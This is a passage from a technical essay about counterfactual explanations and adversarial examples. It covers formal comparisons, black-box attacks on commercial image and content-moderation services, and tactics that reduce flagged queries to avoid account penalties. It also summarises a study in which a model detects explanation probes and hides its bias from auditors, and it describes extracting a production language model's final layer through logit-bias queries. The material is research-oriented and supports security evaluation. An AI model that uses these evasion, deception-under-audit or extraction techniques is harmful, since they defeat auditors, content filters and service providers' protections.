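A method that samples at random can return different explanations for the same decision. If two features matter almost equally, sampling noise determines which ranks first. In a search such as MACEM's, a different early step can lead to a different set of features, because the shrinkage step removes features whose changes are small at that point.

MACEM's experiments were run ten times, each with a different split of the data and so a different model. The averages therefore do not show how much explanations vary for one applicant and one model. Measuring this would require running the search many times with different random directions. Fixing the random seed makes the explanation repeatable, but the choice between equally good explanations is still arbitrary.

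More samples reduce random variation, but they cannot correct a poor choice of base values. A pertinent positive is meant to be the smallest sufficient part of the input, measured from the base values. If the model already gives the base values the same decision as the input by a sufficient margin, this part is empty. With medians as base values, the base input is a typical applicant, who may well be approved by that margin. The ideal pertinent positive would then be empty for every approved applicant.

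The same problem occurs in the other direction in the AI Explainability 360 tutorial, where the base is the lowest value of every feature. The network rejects this "blank" applicant with about 99% confidence, so the blank values are themselves informative. A rejected applicant's pertinent positive would therefore be empty, and an approved applicant's has to overcome a strong rejection. In the tutorial's approval example, the pertinent positive keeps 61 satisfactory accounts but sets the total number of accounts to zero. No real applicant could have this profile, so the network's response to it is poor evidence of how it treats real applicants.

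### Models that recognise the probes

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest model owner can exploit unrealistic queries to hide a model's bias. They trained a detector to distinguish real records from the random variations that LIME and SHAP produce. Their system uses a biased classifier when the detector classifies an input as real, and a harmless classifier otherwise. In their tests, a system could base its decisions about real people on race while the explanations attributed those decisions to harmless features.

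LIME and SHAP worked as designed in these tests. They described the system's responses to their queries, but real people received different responses. More samples would not help, because the additional queries would go to the harmless classifier too.

A counterfactual search could be vulnerable in the same way. MACEM's term for realistic inputs would make its queries harder to detect, but Dhurandhar and colleagues set its weight to zero in their experiments. Counterfactual explanations do have the advantage that people can check them. If Alice raises her score to 72 and meets the other two conditions, she can apply again, and her new application is a real record. A rejection would show that the explanation was wrong, unless the model or other parts of her application had changed in the meantime.

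### What user studies have measured

The expert ratings for CEM and MACEM measured whether explanations seemed reasonable to specialists. A more demanding test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do with a new input. Hase and Bansal ran such a test in 2020 with five explanation methods on text and tabular data, and found clear improvements in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the model's output on tabular data, but not on text.

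Alice needs to do more than predict what the lender's model will decide. She has to understand which changes would get her approved, judge whether she can make them, and make them without worsening another part of her application. The experiments on CEM and MACEM did not include rejected applicants or follow anyone through a second application. A direct test would give some rejected applicants a counterfactual explanation and others a plain list of reasons, then compare how many in each group were approved and how long it took.

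## Formal comparisons of explanations and adversarial examples

The same kind of search can produce both Alice's loan advice and an attack on an image classifier. Researchers disagree about whether the results differ in anything except how people use them. Part of the debate is mathematical, about how close the outputs of the two kinds of algorithm are, and the rest is about what should count as an explanation or an error.

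### The two objectives

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017. They drew on the philosopher David Lewis, who judged a claim such as "with a higher income, she would have got the loan" by what happens in the closest possible world where her income is higher. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, write their search as minimising

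> (f(x) − s)² + λ · d(x, x₀)

Here f(x) is the model's raw score for the favourable class, s is the target score and d is a distance. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%. In the same notation, the Carlini–Wagner objective that ZOO adapted is

> c · loss(x) + d(x, x₀), with every value of x between 0 and 1

Dividing the first objective by λ gives the score term a weight of 1/λ, which plays the same role as c. The main remaining difference is that the squared term penalises a score above the target as much as one below it, while the attack's loss is zero once the class has changed.

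In the formula given by Pawelczyk and colleagues, λ weights the distance, so raising it would keep the search closer to the original input. λ therefore has to be lowered until the score reaches its target, not raised as they describe. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, puts λ on the score term, where raising it does push the score towards the target.

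### A linear model

Suppose a loan model multiplies two features by the weights w = (3, 4) and adds a constant. An applicant scores −5 and needs 0. The smallest change in L2 size runs at right angles to the decision boundary:

> δ = 5/25 · (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8)

This raises the score by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and its length is 1. If d is the squared L2 distance, the counterfactual objective instead gives

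> δ = 5/(λ + 25) · (3, 4)

With λ = 25, the change is (0.3, 0.4) and the score reaches −2.5. With λ = 1, the change is about (0.577, 0.769) and the score is −0.19. The change approaches (0.6, 0.8) as λ tends to 0, but for any positive λ the applicant remains below the boundary. Setting λ to 0 does not help, because every point on the boundary then has the same loss, including the distant one reached by a change of (−5, 5).

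A lender can avoid the shortfall by setting the target slightly past the boundary. With a target of 0.1, any λ below 0.5 gives a change that gets the applicant approved.

In an earlier version of the paper, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) claimed exact equivalence at λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), which is 25/24 here. Substituting this into their Lemma 1 gives (0.576, 0.768) and a score of −0.2, so the claim was wrong because they had dropped a factor of 1/λ in the proof. They also noticed that this value of λ could be negative, which would reward moving further away. The published version restores the missing factor and states the equivalence only as λ tends to 0.

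The attack reaches the boundary more easily. Pawelczyk and colleagues derive its change as c · w, which equals (0.6, 0.8) if c is 0.2. That formula holds only up to the boundary, because beyond it the loss is zero and moving further only adds distance. At c = 10, the value ZOO used on ImageNet, the formula would give (30, 40), but the true minimum is still at (0.6, 0.8). The match therefore holds for any c of at least 0.2, a wider range than the theorem states.

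DeepFool steps straight to the boundary of a linear approximation and also finds (0.6, 0.8). This result matches the counterfactual when λ tends to 0 and the target is 0. If the lender sets a target of 1 to leave a safety margin, the two results are 0.2 apart.

### How much the theorems establish

For other values of λ and c, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between the counterfactual and the Carlini–Wagner example. With m for the required rise in score and I for the identity matrix, it is

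> ‖(m/λ) · (I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²)) − cI‖ · ‖w‖

In the loan example with λ = 1 and c = 0.2, the two results are 0.04 apart and the bound is 24. With λ = 0.01, the true distance falls to 0.0004 but the bound rises to about 2,500. The bound becomes less informative as the results get closer because the matrix norm also covers directions at right angles to w, in which neither method moves.

The equivalence itself follows from simple geometry. There is only one shortest path from a point to a flat boundary, so any two methods that minimise the same distance must find it. Pawelczyk and colleagues used L2 distance for both methods to make the comparison fair, but attacks and explanations often use different distances:

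| Distance | Smallest change that raises the score by 5 |
|---|---|
| L2 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| L1, common in explanations | (0, 1.25) |
| L∞, common in attacks | (0.714, 0.714) |

The L1 result changes one feature and would be easy to explain to an applicant, while the L∞ result changes both equally. Wachter and colleagues suggested an L1 distance that divides each change by how much the feature typically varies. If the first feature varies twice as much as the second, the smallest change under this distance becomes (1.67, 0), and the applicant would be told about the first feature instead of the second. The same could happen to Alice after rescaling.

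The theorems also assume that the model is roughly linear between the original and the altered input. This is more likely to hold for an attack that changes each pixel by 8/255 than for a counterfactual explanation that advises someone to wait sixteen months. The formulas would divide by zero for decision trees and forests, whose gradient is usually zero. If a model is close to linear, a tester who doesn't have its weights can estimate them from queries and still use the comparison.

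### Lending and bail data

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the methods on three datasets: Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, the last of which was also used to test MACEM. Adult has records of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 10,000 defendants, and the task is to predict whether to release them on bail. For each dataset, the researchers trained a small neural network and a logistic regression, which is linear before its final conversion to a probability. Every search started from an unfavourable decision and looked for a favourable one. The searches could change any feature, including age and gender.

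They also compared C-CHVAE, which produces counterfactual explanations, with the natural adversarial example attack (NAE). Both use a generative model to compress the input into a short code, look for the nearest code that decodes to an input of another class, and return that input. This keeps the result similar to real data.

The table gives the average rank correlation between the changes that two methods made to the same input. A value of 1 means the methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

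| Data and model | Wachter and Carlini–Wagner | Wachter and DeepFool | Wachter and NAE | C-CHVAE and Carlini–Wagner | C-CHVAE and NAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
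| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

An explanation resembles an attack most when both use the same kind of search. Wachter's explanations agree with gradient attacks at 0.88 or more, but with the generative attack at only 0.44 to 0.83. On this evidence, the search method affects the result more than whether it was meant to explain or to deceive. Comparing the two explanation methods directly would have tested this further.

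The highest correlations are partly a result of the experimental setup. C-CHVAE and NAE originally used different kinds of generative model, but these experiments used the same one for both. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that this makes the two objectives identical, provided that C-CHVAE does not hold any features fixed.

For logistic regression, the correlations between Wachter's method and the gradient attacks are 0.88 to 0.95, lower than the theory predicts. Both changes should be multiples of w whatever the values of λ and c, which would make every correlation exactly 1. The difference may be due to Wachter's method using the Adam optimiser, whose steps need not follow the gradient's direction. The limits on feature values could also contribute.

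All the results stayed within the theoretical bounds. For logistic regression, the theorem guarantees this if the solvers work properly, so the check is informative only for the neural networks. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that popular explanation algorithms produce results extremely similar to those of well-known attacks, and they ask whether lenders who issue such explanations are tricking their own models. The experiments cannot answer that question because the researchers did not check whether the favourable decisions on the altered records were wrong.

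### Whether the model is wrong

Freiesleben defines a counterfactual as the closest input to the original that the model puts in a different class. The model must also put an adversarial example in a different class, but the example only has to lie within a chosen distance of the original, and the model's answer must be wrong.

His main argument uses an imaginary classifier that is right about every input that has a correct label. A search starting from a handwritten 3 could still find a similar-looking 9, so the classifier has counterfactuals. But nobody could fool it, so it has no adversarial examples. The two concepts must therefore differ, even if one search finds both.

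Freiesleben gives two examples of a rejected loan applicant. In the first, the bank tells her it would have approved the loan if her salary were €5,000 higher and she had one fewer outstanding loan. In the second, she gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has, which the bank is unlikely to check. The pets have no bearing on whether she can repay, so he treats this change as an attack. Invisible noise that makes a model classify a 3 as a 5 is a clearer case of an attack, since people can see that the image still shows a 3.

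The loan example is harder because the correct label is usually unknown. If the label is whether the applicant would repay, the bank never learns it for the people it rejects. The definition also has the odd consequence that the applicant's false claim about pets isn't an adversarial example if she would have repaid. She would have deceived the bank, but into correcting a mistaken rejection.

Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels can be expensive or unavailable, so he suggests a causal test instead. Under this test, an adversarial example changes something that does not cause the outcome but still affects the prediction. The test works well for the pets example but is less clear for Alice, who could raise the average age of her accounts by waiting. If account age only indicates reliability and does not cause it, waiting might get her approved without making her any more likely to repay.

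His second criterion, closeness, matters more for explanations than for attacks. Suppose a higher salary alone would get a rejected woman approved, but the bank tells her that a man with that salary would be approved. The statement is accurate, but it wrongly suggests that gender affected the decision. An attacker doesn't have this problem and may even prefer a larger change, because it is more likely to work on other models.

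This makes rough searches riskier for explanations than for attacks. The AI Explainability 360 tutorial's recommendation went well past the boundary, so it would not count as a counterfactual in Freiesleben's sense. Freiesleben accepts that such results can still be useful, but he warns against explaining a model through a surrogate, because the surrogate's boundary may differ from the model's.

### Whether the change means anything

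In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, but argue that a change to an input explains a decision only if people understand the features involved. For example, an applicant can understand a change in income, but a change in the redness of one pixel doesn't help anyone understand why a model classified an image as a building.

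Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example a counterfactual "by a different name". One of their two reasons for still treating it differently was that attacks used unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many variables. Browne and Swift reply with the one-pixel attack, which often changes an image's class by altering a single visible pixel. This change is as sparse as possible but is still not an explanation.

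The second reason was that adversarial images do not belong to any possible world. Browne and Swift point out that such images have fooled classifiers even after being printed and photographed with poor cameras, so an attacker can put them in the world whether or not they would arise naturally.

For deep networks, they would like explanations in terms of concepts the network has learned. In their imagined example, a network labels a picture "building" because a unit that responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32. An activation of 0.87 would have changed the label to "car". But many units have no clear meaning. For example, researchers have found one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

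Browne and Swift's criterion works well for the noisy 3, whose altered pixels mean nothing individually, but less well for the pets. "Two more pets would have got you the loan" is easy to understand and, if true, reveals a serious fault in the model. It therefore explains the decision, but an applicant can also use it to deceive the bank. A change can meet both Browne and Swift's criterion, which tests whether the change can explain something, and Freiesleben's, which tests whether the model has made an error.

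Freiesleben objects that researchers have attacked models that use meaningful tabular features and have produced apparently meaningful counterfactuals for images. For example, CEM turns an image of a 3 into a 5 by adding a line. No single pixel in the line means anything, but people recognise the line as a whole. Meaning therefore depends on the pattern of changes as well as on the features, and a search on raw pixels can sometimes find a meaningful pattern with a suitable penalty.

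### Plausible, actionable and causally possible changes

Many researchers add requirements to the search instead of relying on a definition. A plausible change leads to an input that resembles real data. An actionable change alters only features the person can control. A causally possible change accounts for what else would change as a result.

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, suggest plausibility as a way to distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples. They also show that a pertinent negative is a counterfactual that minimises L1 distance. Their version omits MACEM's rule that features may only move away from their base values. Because of this rule, MACEM searches a smaller set and may return a larger change.

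The table applies the criteria to three changes.

| Question | Claiming two extra pets | Earning €5,000 more | Adding invisible noise to a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model's new answer wrong? | Yes, if she would default | No, if she would now repay | Yes |
| Do people understand the change? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the new input resemble real data? | Yes | Yes | Depends on the measure |
| Can someone make the change? | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, with software |
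| Can it happen with nothing else changing? | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

The claim about pets meets every requirement that people add to explanations, since applicants with more pets exist and she could buy two. An explanation can therefore be plausible, actionable and causally possible even when the model's reasons are bad.

The higher salary is the most sensible advice, but it is the only change that probably cannot happen without other changes. Freiesleben notes that the applicant might need five years to earn it, and the bank could then reject her because of her age or because it has changed its model. A search that treats salary and age as independent describes the model correctly but may produce poor advice.

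A plausibility test based on pixel distance would accept the noisy image because it is very close to a real photograph, but a test based on a generative model might reject it if the model assigns low probability to such noise. Attackers can use the same constraints, as NAE does, so a plausible result may not be a genuine explanation.

A bank can't tell from the altered record alone whether an applicant earned the higher salary or invented it, because the numbers are the same either way. It has to verify the salary from other evidence, and a feature it can't verify is a poor basis for a decision.

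### Robust models and meaningful changes

Freiesleben favours a 2019 proposal that classifiers rely on patterns people do not use, which predict the class well but are easy to disturb. This suggests that training a model to ignore such patterns would make its counterfactuals more meaningful.

A simple linear model illustrates why. Suppose a score depends on one visible feature with a weight of 3 and on 10,000 pixel values with weights of 0.1, and the score has to rise by 5. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by L2 norm, moves each pixel value by 0.0046, about one step in an 8-bit file. The visible feature accounts for 8% of the squared size of the change. If robust training reduces the pixel weights to 0.01, that share rises to 90%.

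| Model | Length of the smallest change | Change in the visible feature | Change in each pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.0046 |
| Robust | 1.58 | 1.50 | 0.0050 |

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) describes the same pattern in image classifiers, where attacks on robust models produce meaningful changes but plain attacks are impractical for explaining other models. The paper also argues that an explanation method should work for any classifier. Someone who wants to understand a model already in use learns little from the counterfactuals of a more robust replacement.

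Robust accuracy partly measures the benefit. If no change within 8/255 alters a model's answer, every counterfactual must be larger than that. Attacks on the 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison succeeded on about 39% of the images that the models had classified correctly, so at least that share had a counterfactual within 8/255, which would probably have been hard to see. For the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench, every image had such a counterfactual. These figures measure the size of the changes, but a larger change could still be meaningless.

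Freiesleben rejects counterfactual distance as a measure of robustness on tabular data. A loan applicant just below a reasonable income threshold should need only a small raise to be approved, so a nearby counterfactual does not indicate a fault in the model. A lender who trained a model to resist all small changes could make it harder for applicants to reverse a rejection.

### What plausibility constraints can hide

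Suppose an explanation tool can change only the visible feature in the linear example. It reports a change of 5/3, or 1.67, for both the ordinary and robust models, because the visible feature has the same weight in each. An attacker who can alter the pixels needs a change of only 0.48 to fool the ordinary model, compared with 1.58 for the robust one. Someone who saw only the explanations would think the models were equally hard to fool.

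Limits on which features may change can hide unfairness in the same way. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that explanation methods usually hold race, age and gender fixed because applicants cannot act on advice to change them. But a search that never changes race cannot reveal that a different race would have led to approval. Browne and Swift argue that such a counterfactual is still an explanation, even if it gives people grounds to disregard the decision.

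An auditor can run the search with and without the constraints. If the unconstrained change is much smaller, or involves features that should not matter, the constrained explanation leaves out something important about the model. In the linear example, the constrained change is 3.5 times as long as the unconstrained one for the ordinary model and 1.05 times as long for the robust one.

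## Evidence from deployed systems

An auditor with a copy of a model can run such searches as often as necessary, but outsiders must query a company's service, which may charge for queries, limit them, alter images before classifying them, or close accounts. Researchers have attacked a few commercial services, and other researchers have looked for signs that criminals do the same.

### Demonstrations on commercial image services

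*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels the contents of photographs. The service returned up to ten labels per image, each with a "confidence score". The scores did not add up to 1, and Google had not published a full list of possible labels. A tester who wanted an image labelled "dog" could see the score for "dog" only when that label was among those returned.

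The researchers therefore started with a photograph of a dog and moved it towards a photograph of skiers, keeping "dog" on the service's list of labels and estimating gradients with natural evolution strategies. The final image looked like the photograph of skiers, but the service's top label was "dog", at 91%. "Skiing" had disappeared from the list, although "snow" (84%) and "winter" (67%) were still correct. Each pixel value could differ from its value in the skiing photograph by up to 0.1, twice the limit in their laboratory tests.

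Ilyas and colleagues give no query count for this image. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates about 20,000 queries, based on about 170 gradient steps. The published settings imply 50 or 100 queries per gradient estimate, depending on how the algorithm is read. That makes 8,500 or 17,000 queries, not counting those used to set the step size, so the 2019 estimate is plausible but rough.

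Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. One recognised over 500 brands and the other over 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned names with confidence scores, but the attack used only the top name. The researchers cropped their photographs to 100×100 pixels and published five adversarial images for each model.

Clarifai's models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. For most images, the mean squared change per pixel value was between about 0.001 and 0.01, compared with 0.0000001 on ResNet-50. The Clarifai range corresponds to a typical shift of 8 to 25 brightness levels out of 255, and some of the images had slightly noticeable noise. Brendel and colleagues don't report a query count or success rate for Clarifai, but on ResNet-50 the attack averaged 1.2 million queries per image.

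A single adversarial image proves that a service had a weakness and that an outsider could find it. Estimating a success rate also requires knowing how many images the researchers tried and how they chose them. Ten successes on ten randomly chosen images would support a success rate of at least 74%, with 95% confidence. But Brendel's group selected photographs with clearly visible brands and faces, and did not report how many attempts failed. Both demonstrations also apply to past systems, the models that Google and Clarifai ran in about 2017.

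Surrogate attacks on commercial services are older still. Ilyas and colleagues describe one on Clarifai that required no queries to the service but succeeded with only 18% of its targeted examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also relies on transfer, and uses gradients to choose which parts of an input to change. Since real attackers may not compute gradients, it also considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. The main attack uses gradients, so its results do not measure what an outsider could achieve with queries alone.

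### Price, speed and file formats

In 2018, Clarifai gave customers 2,500 free predictions from its detector of sexual images, then charged at least $2.40 per thousand. The table applies this price to the attacks that Ilyas and colleagues ran in the laboratory on Inception-v3. The attacks aimed to make the model predict a randomly chosen class and could change each pixel value by up to 0.05.

| What the attack could see | Success | Median queries | Cost at Clarifai's 2018 price | Time at one query per second |
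|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 | 3 hours |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 | 14 hours |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | about $6,500 | 31 days |

Later attacks need far fewer queries, at least when any wrong class will do. RayS fooled ResNet-50 with a median of 296 queries per image, which would have fitted within the free allowance and taken about five minutes. Price is therefore a small obstacle to getting one image misclassified, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to test hundreds.

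In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) say earlier tests on commercial systems used only three to five images because of this expense. They ran RayS on 200 ImageNet images that another classifier had confidently labelled as unsafe. The target was an unnamed commercial detector of sexual content, which rated each image from 1 ("highly unlikely") to 5 ("highly likely"). They treated 4 and 5 as detections.

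This detector accepted only 8-bit images, so RayS could not detect reductions of less than 1/255 in the distance to the boundary. After 225 queries, the median change was 32/255, large enough to notice. On an undefended ResNet-50 with unrounded inputs, RayS had reached 8/255 after 328 queries. Debenedetti and colleagues think rounding explains the difference, but the detector may also be more robust. Running RayS on ResNet-50 with rounded images would help separate the two causes.

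Services can also resize, crop or compress an image before the model receives it. Suppose a tester uploads a 1,000×1,000 colour photograph (3 million values) and the service shrinks it to 224×224 (150,528 values). Fifty random directions at full size capture about 0.0017% of the gradient's squared length. A tester who knew the final size could search the small image and capture 0.033%, about twenty times as much. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini found in 2022 that ignoring one such preprocessing step could make label-only attacks up to seven times less effective.

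### Queries that trigger a penalty

A social network treats some queries very differently from others. If its filter passes an uploaded picture, the network simply publishes it. If the filter flags the picture, the network may restrict or close the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count flagged queries separately and write the cost of an attack as

> c₀ · (number of queries) + c_f · (number of flagged queries)

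where c₀ is the cost of any query and c_f is the additional cost of a flagged one.

They first measured how many flagged queries existing attacks make on ResNet-50, counting a query as flagged if the network still gave the image its original class. The figures are the median number of queries needed to reach an L2 distance of 10 or an L∞ distance of 8/255.

| Attack | Distance | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
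|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | L∞ | 328 | 244 | 74% |

Attacks that sample around a nearly flat boundary should have about half of their queries flagged. Score-based attacks would do even worse, because they usually start from the original image and every query is flagged until the first success.

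An attack can avoid many flagged queries while measuring the distance to the boundary. Suppose the boundary lies somewhere on an interval of length 1 and the attacker wants to locate it to within 0.001. Binary search takes ten queries, about five of them flagged. The attacker could instead start at the misclassified end and move towards the original image in steps of 0.001. This can take 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. As a compromise, the attacker could take steps of about 0.03 until the first flag, then go back one step and continue in steps of 0.001. This takes at most about 63 queries and triggers at most two flags.

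With the one-flag method and a rule for stopping early, RayS reached 8/255 on three image tasks with 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half its usual number, but made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries. The trade-off was much worse for HopSkipJump under an L2 limit. On ImageNet, the modified version made about 340 fewer flagged queries but over 1.1 million more unflagged ones, so it saves money only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an unflagged one.

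Debenedetti and colleagues put the true ratio between 1,000 and 10,000, so their estimate does not settle whether the modified HopSkipJump is worthwhile. They based the estimate on published rules from 2023. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations but allowed 1,000 photos in an album, and Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. These upload limits may overstate how many images an attacker can submit unnoticed, because a thousand nearly identical pictures would probably trigger a query-history detector.

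On the commercial detector, ordinary RayS made 172 flagged queries out of 225 to reach the median change of 32/255. The modified version made 79 out of 311. The service did not penalise flagged queries, because its customers naturally send it sexual images. If a platform restricted accounts after seven violations, as Facebook did, the ordinary attack would use up 25 accounts and the modified one 12, assuming the platform did not link the accounts.

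Two later papers disagree with parts of this approach. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) proposes minimising the total cost rather than flagged queries alone. Its method uses a more cautious form of binary search and samples more often where a flag is unlikely, so an attacker can adjust the search to the cost of a flag.

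### What observed attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computation.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which were left for experts to judge. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found techniques that attackers have known for decades.

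*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) lists cropping, masking and stretched logos among the techniques on the 100 pages analysed. It describes the pages as having evaded the classifier, which is true only in a limited sense, because the classifier was uncertain about them and they went to human reviewers. In its own tests, the red team found that similarly basic methods fooled many vision models.

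A 2021 contest provides rare evidence of what skilled people can do without an algorithm. Participants had to get phishing pages past black-box detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing, using human judgement instead of a gradient estimate to guide their search by query. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so achieving a low query count may have taken many hours of work.

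Academic papers on attacks and defences rarely account for human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 such papers, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. None measured human effort, and the three that gave a cost in dollars included only expenses.

Some deployed systems also give an attacker little feedback to guide a search. In Facebook's spam detection, the first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries. The final decision draws on several layers and is not immediate, so an attacker may be unable to tell which query caused a restriction, or whether the deep-learning model contributed.

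Intrusion detectors, which monitor network traffic for attacks, are not built to answer outsiders' queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that their input features are highly correlated and constrained, so an attacker cannot change each one freely, as they could with pixels. It considers the most practical attack to be blind changes, which need no queries or knowledge of the model. The paper uses this to argue against expensive defences. Its claim that no real attacker is known to have used gradients comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, so it is not a second, independent finding.

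*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found that evasion and poisoning (tampering with training data) occur in practice, but less often than ordinary security incidents. Among the earlier studies it summarises, one based on 15 interviews found evidence of rudimentary attacks, and another found low awareness of machine-learning security among 83 practitioners. Surveys can uncover incidents that never reached the press, but they miss attacks that practitioners didn't notice or recognise.

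### Rare or unnoticed

Attackers may rarely use zeroth-order optimisation because easier methods work. A phisher can redesign a whole page and has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of the original. Researchers set that limit so that the correct label stays the same. In the phishing contest, two of the top three teams used no automated search, which supports this explanation. An optimiser is more attractive when an attacker has to preserve a particular picture, such as a banned photograph they want to post.

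Such attacks may instead happen without anyone recognising them. When an adversarial example works, the filter labels it harmless and raises no alarm. Apruzzese and colleagues examined only pages the detector was uncertain about, so they would have missed a page that a search had altered until the detector confidently classified it as harmless. An analyst also cannot tell from a stretched logo whether its designer relied on experience or tried hundreds of versions. Similarly, the incident database can include only attacks that someone noticed, understood and reported.

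Direct evidence that simple methods work in phishing favours the first explanation there. The evidence is too weak to give a rate for query attacks in general, and Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" on whether real attackers compute gradients.

Service providers could produce better evidence from their own logs by reporting how often they find long runs of nearly identical submissions and what share of those runs end in a wrong label. These figures would still miss attackers who use unlinked accounts or a surrogate model.

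### Interface changes after query research

Language-model services also return scores, and researchers have used query-only searches to test the models' safeguards. However, the best-documented response to query research followed an attack that extracted part of a model rather than searching for an input.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, up to a mathematical transformation that queries cannot determine, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. This layer turns h internal numbers into a score, called a logit, for each token (a word or piece of a word the model can produce). A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but every list of logits is a combination of the same h patterns, so once a tester has collected h independent lists, every further list is a combination of those. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the number of independent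 lists stopped growing at 2,048, the true value of h.

OpenAI's interface did not return full lists. It gave log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Together, these options revealed the rest. Suppose a tester adds a bias of 20 to an unlikely token, and the model then gives it a probability of 90% and the former favourite 5%. The token's biased logit is ln(90/5), or 2.9, above the favourite's, so its true logit is 17.1 below. Repeating this for every token recovers the full list, apart from a constant. (The printed formula subtracts the bias where it should add it.)

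For OpenAI's ada model, finding h cost about $1 and recovering the layer about $4. For one version of GPT-3.5, finding h cost $200. Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering the layer would cost another $2,000, but they did not extract it, to protect the model's security. These results are much stronger evidence than a few selected photographs, because the team found the correct h for all five models it attacked and OpenAI checked the answers against the true values. However, the researchers saw no immediate practical harm from learning this layer.

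The researchers obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers and deleted the data afterwards. They also told every service they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with the "echo" option, which had provided scores for the words of the prompt as well as the reply.

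These changes can inconvenience other customers, such as those who use the bias option to restrict a model's replies to a fixed set of words. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing the option with a list of forbidden tokens, or letting customers use the bias or log-probabilities, but not both, in one query.

The attack still works if the service hides the log-probabilities but keeps the bias option. A tester can adjust the biases until a token just becomes the model's top output, much as a label-only attack searches for the decision boundary. The best method of this kind needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the service returned five log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack would cost about ten times as much overall. At that rate, measuring the version of GPT-3.5 that cost $200 would cost about $2,000, which a competitor could easily afford.

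## Legal and ethical arguments over probing by query

Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's approval before extracting part of its models. Most outside testers have no such agreement and may not know whether they need one.

### Terms of service and computer-misuse law

Companies have a reasonable case for banning adversarial testing in their terms of service. A long run of nearly identical images looks the same whether a researcher or an attacker submits it, and the company pays for the computing either way. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, accept that such terms deter misuse. They object that the terms of leading AI companies also prohibit independent tests for most sensitive flaws, so researchers acting in good faith risk losing their accounts or being sued.

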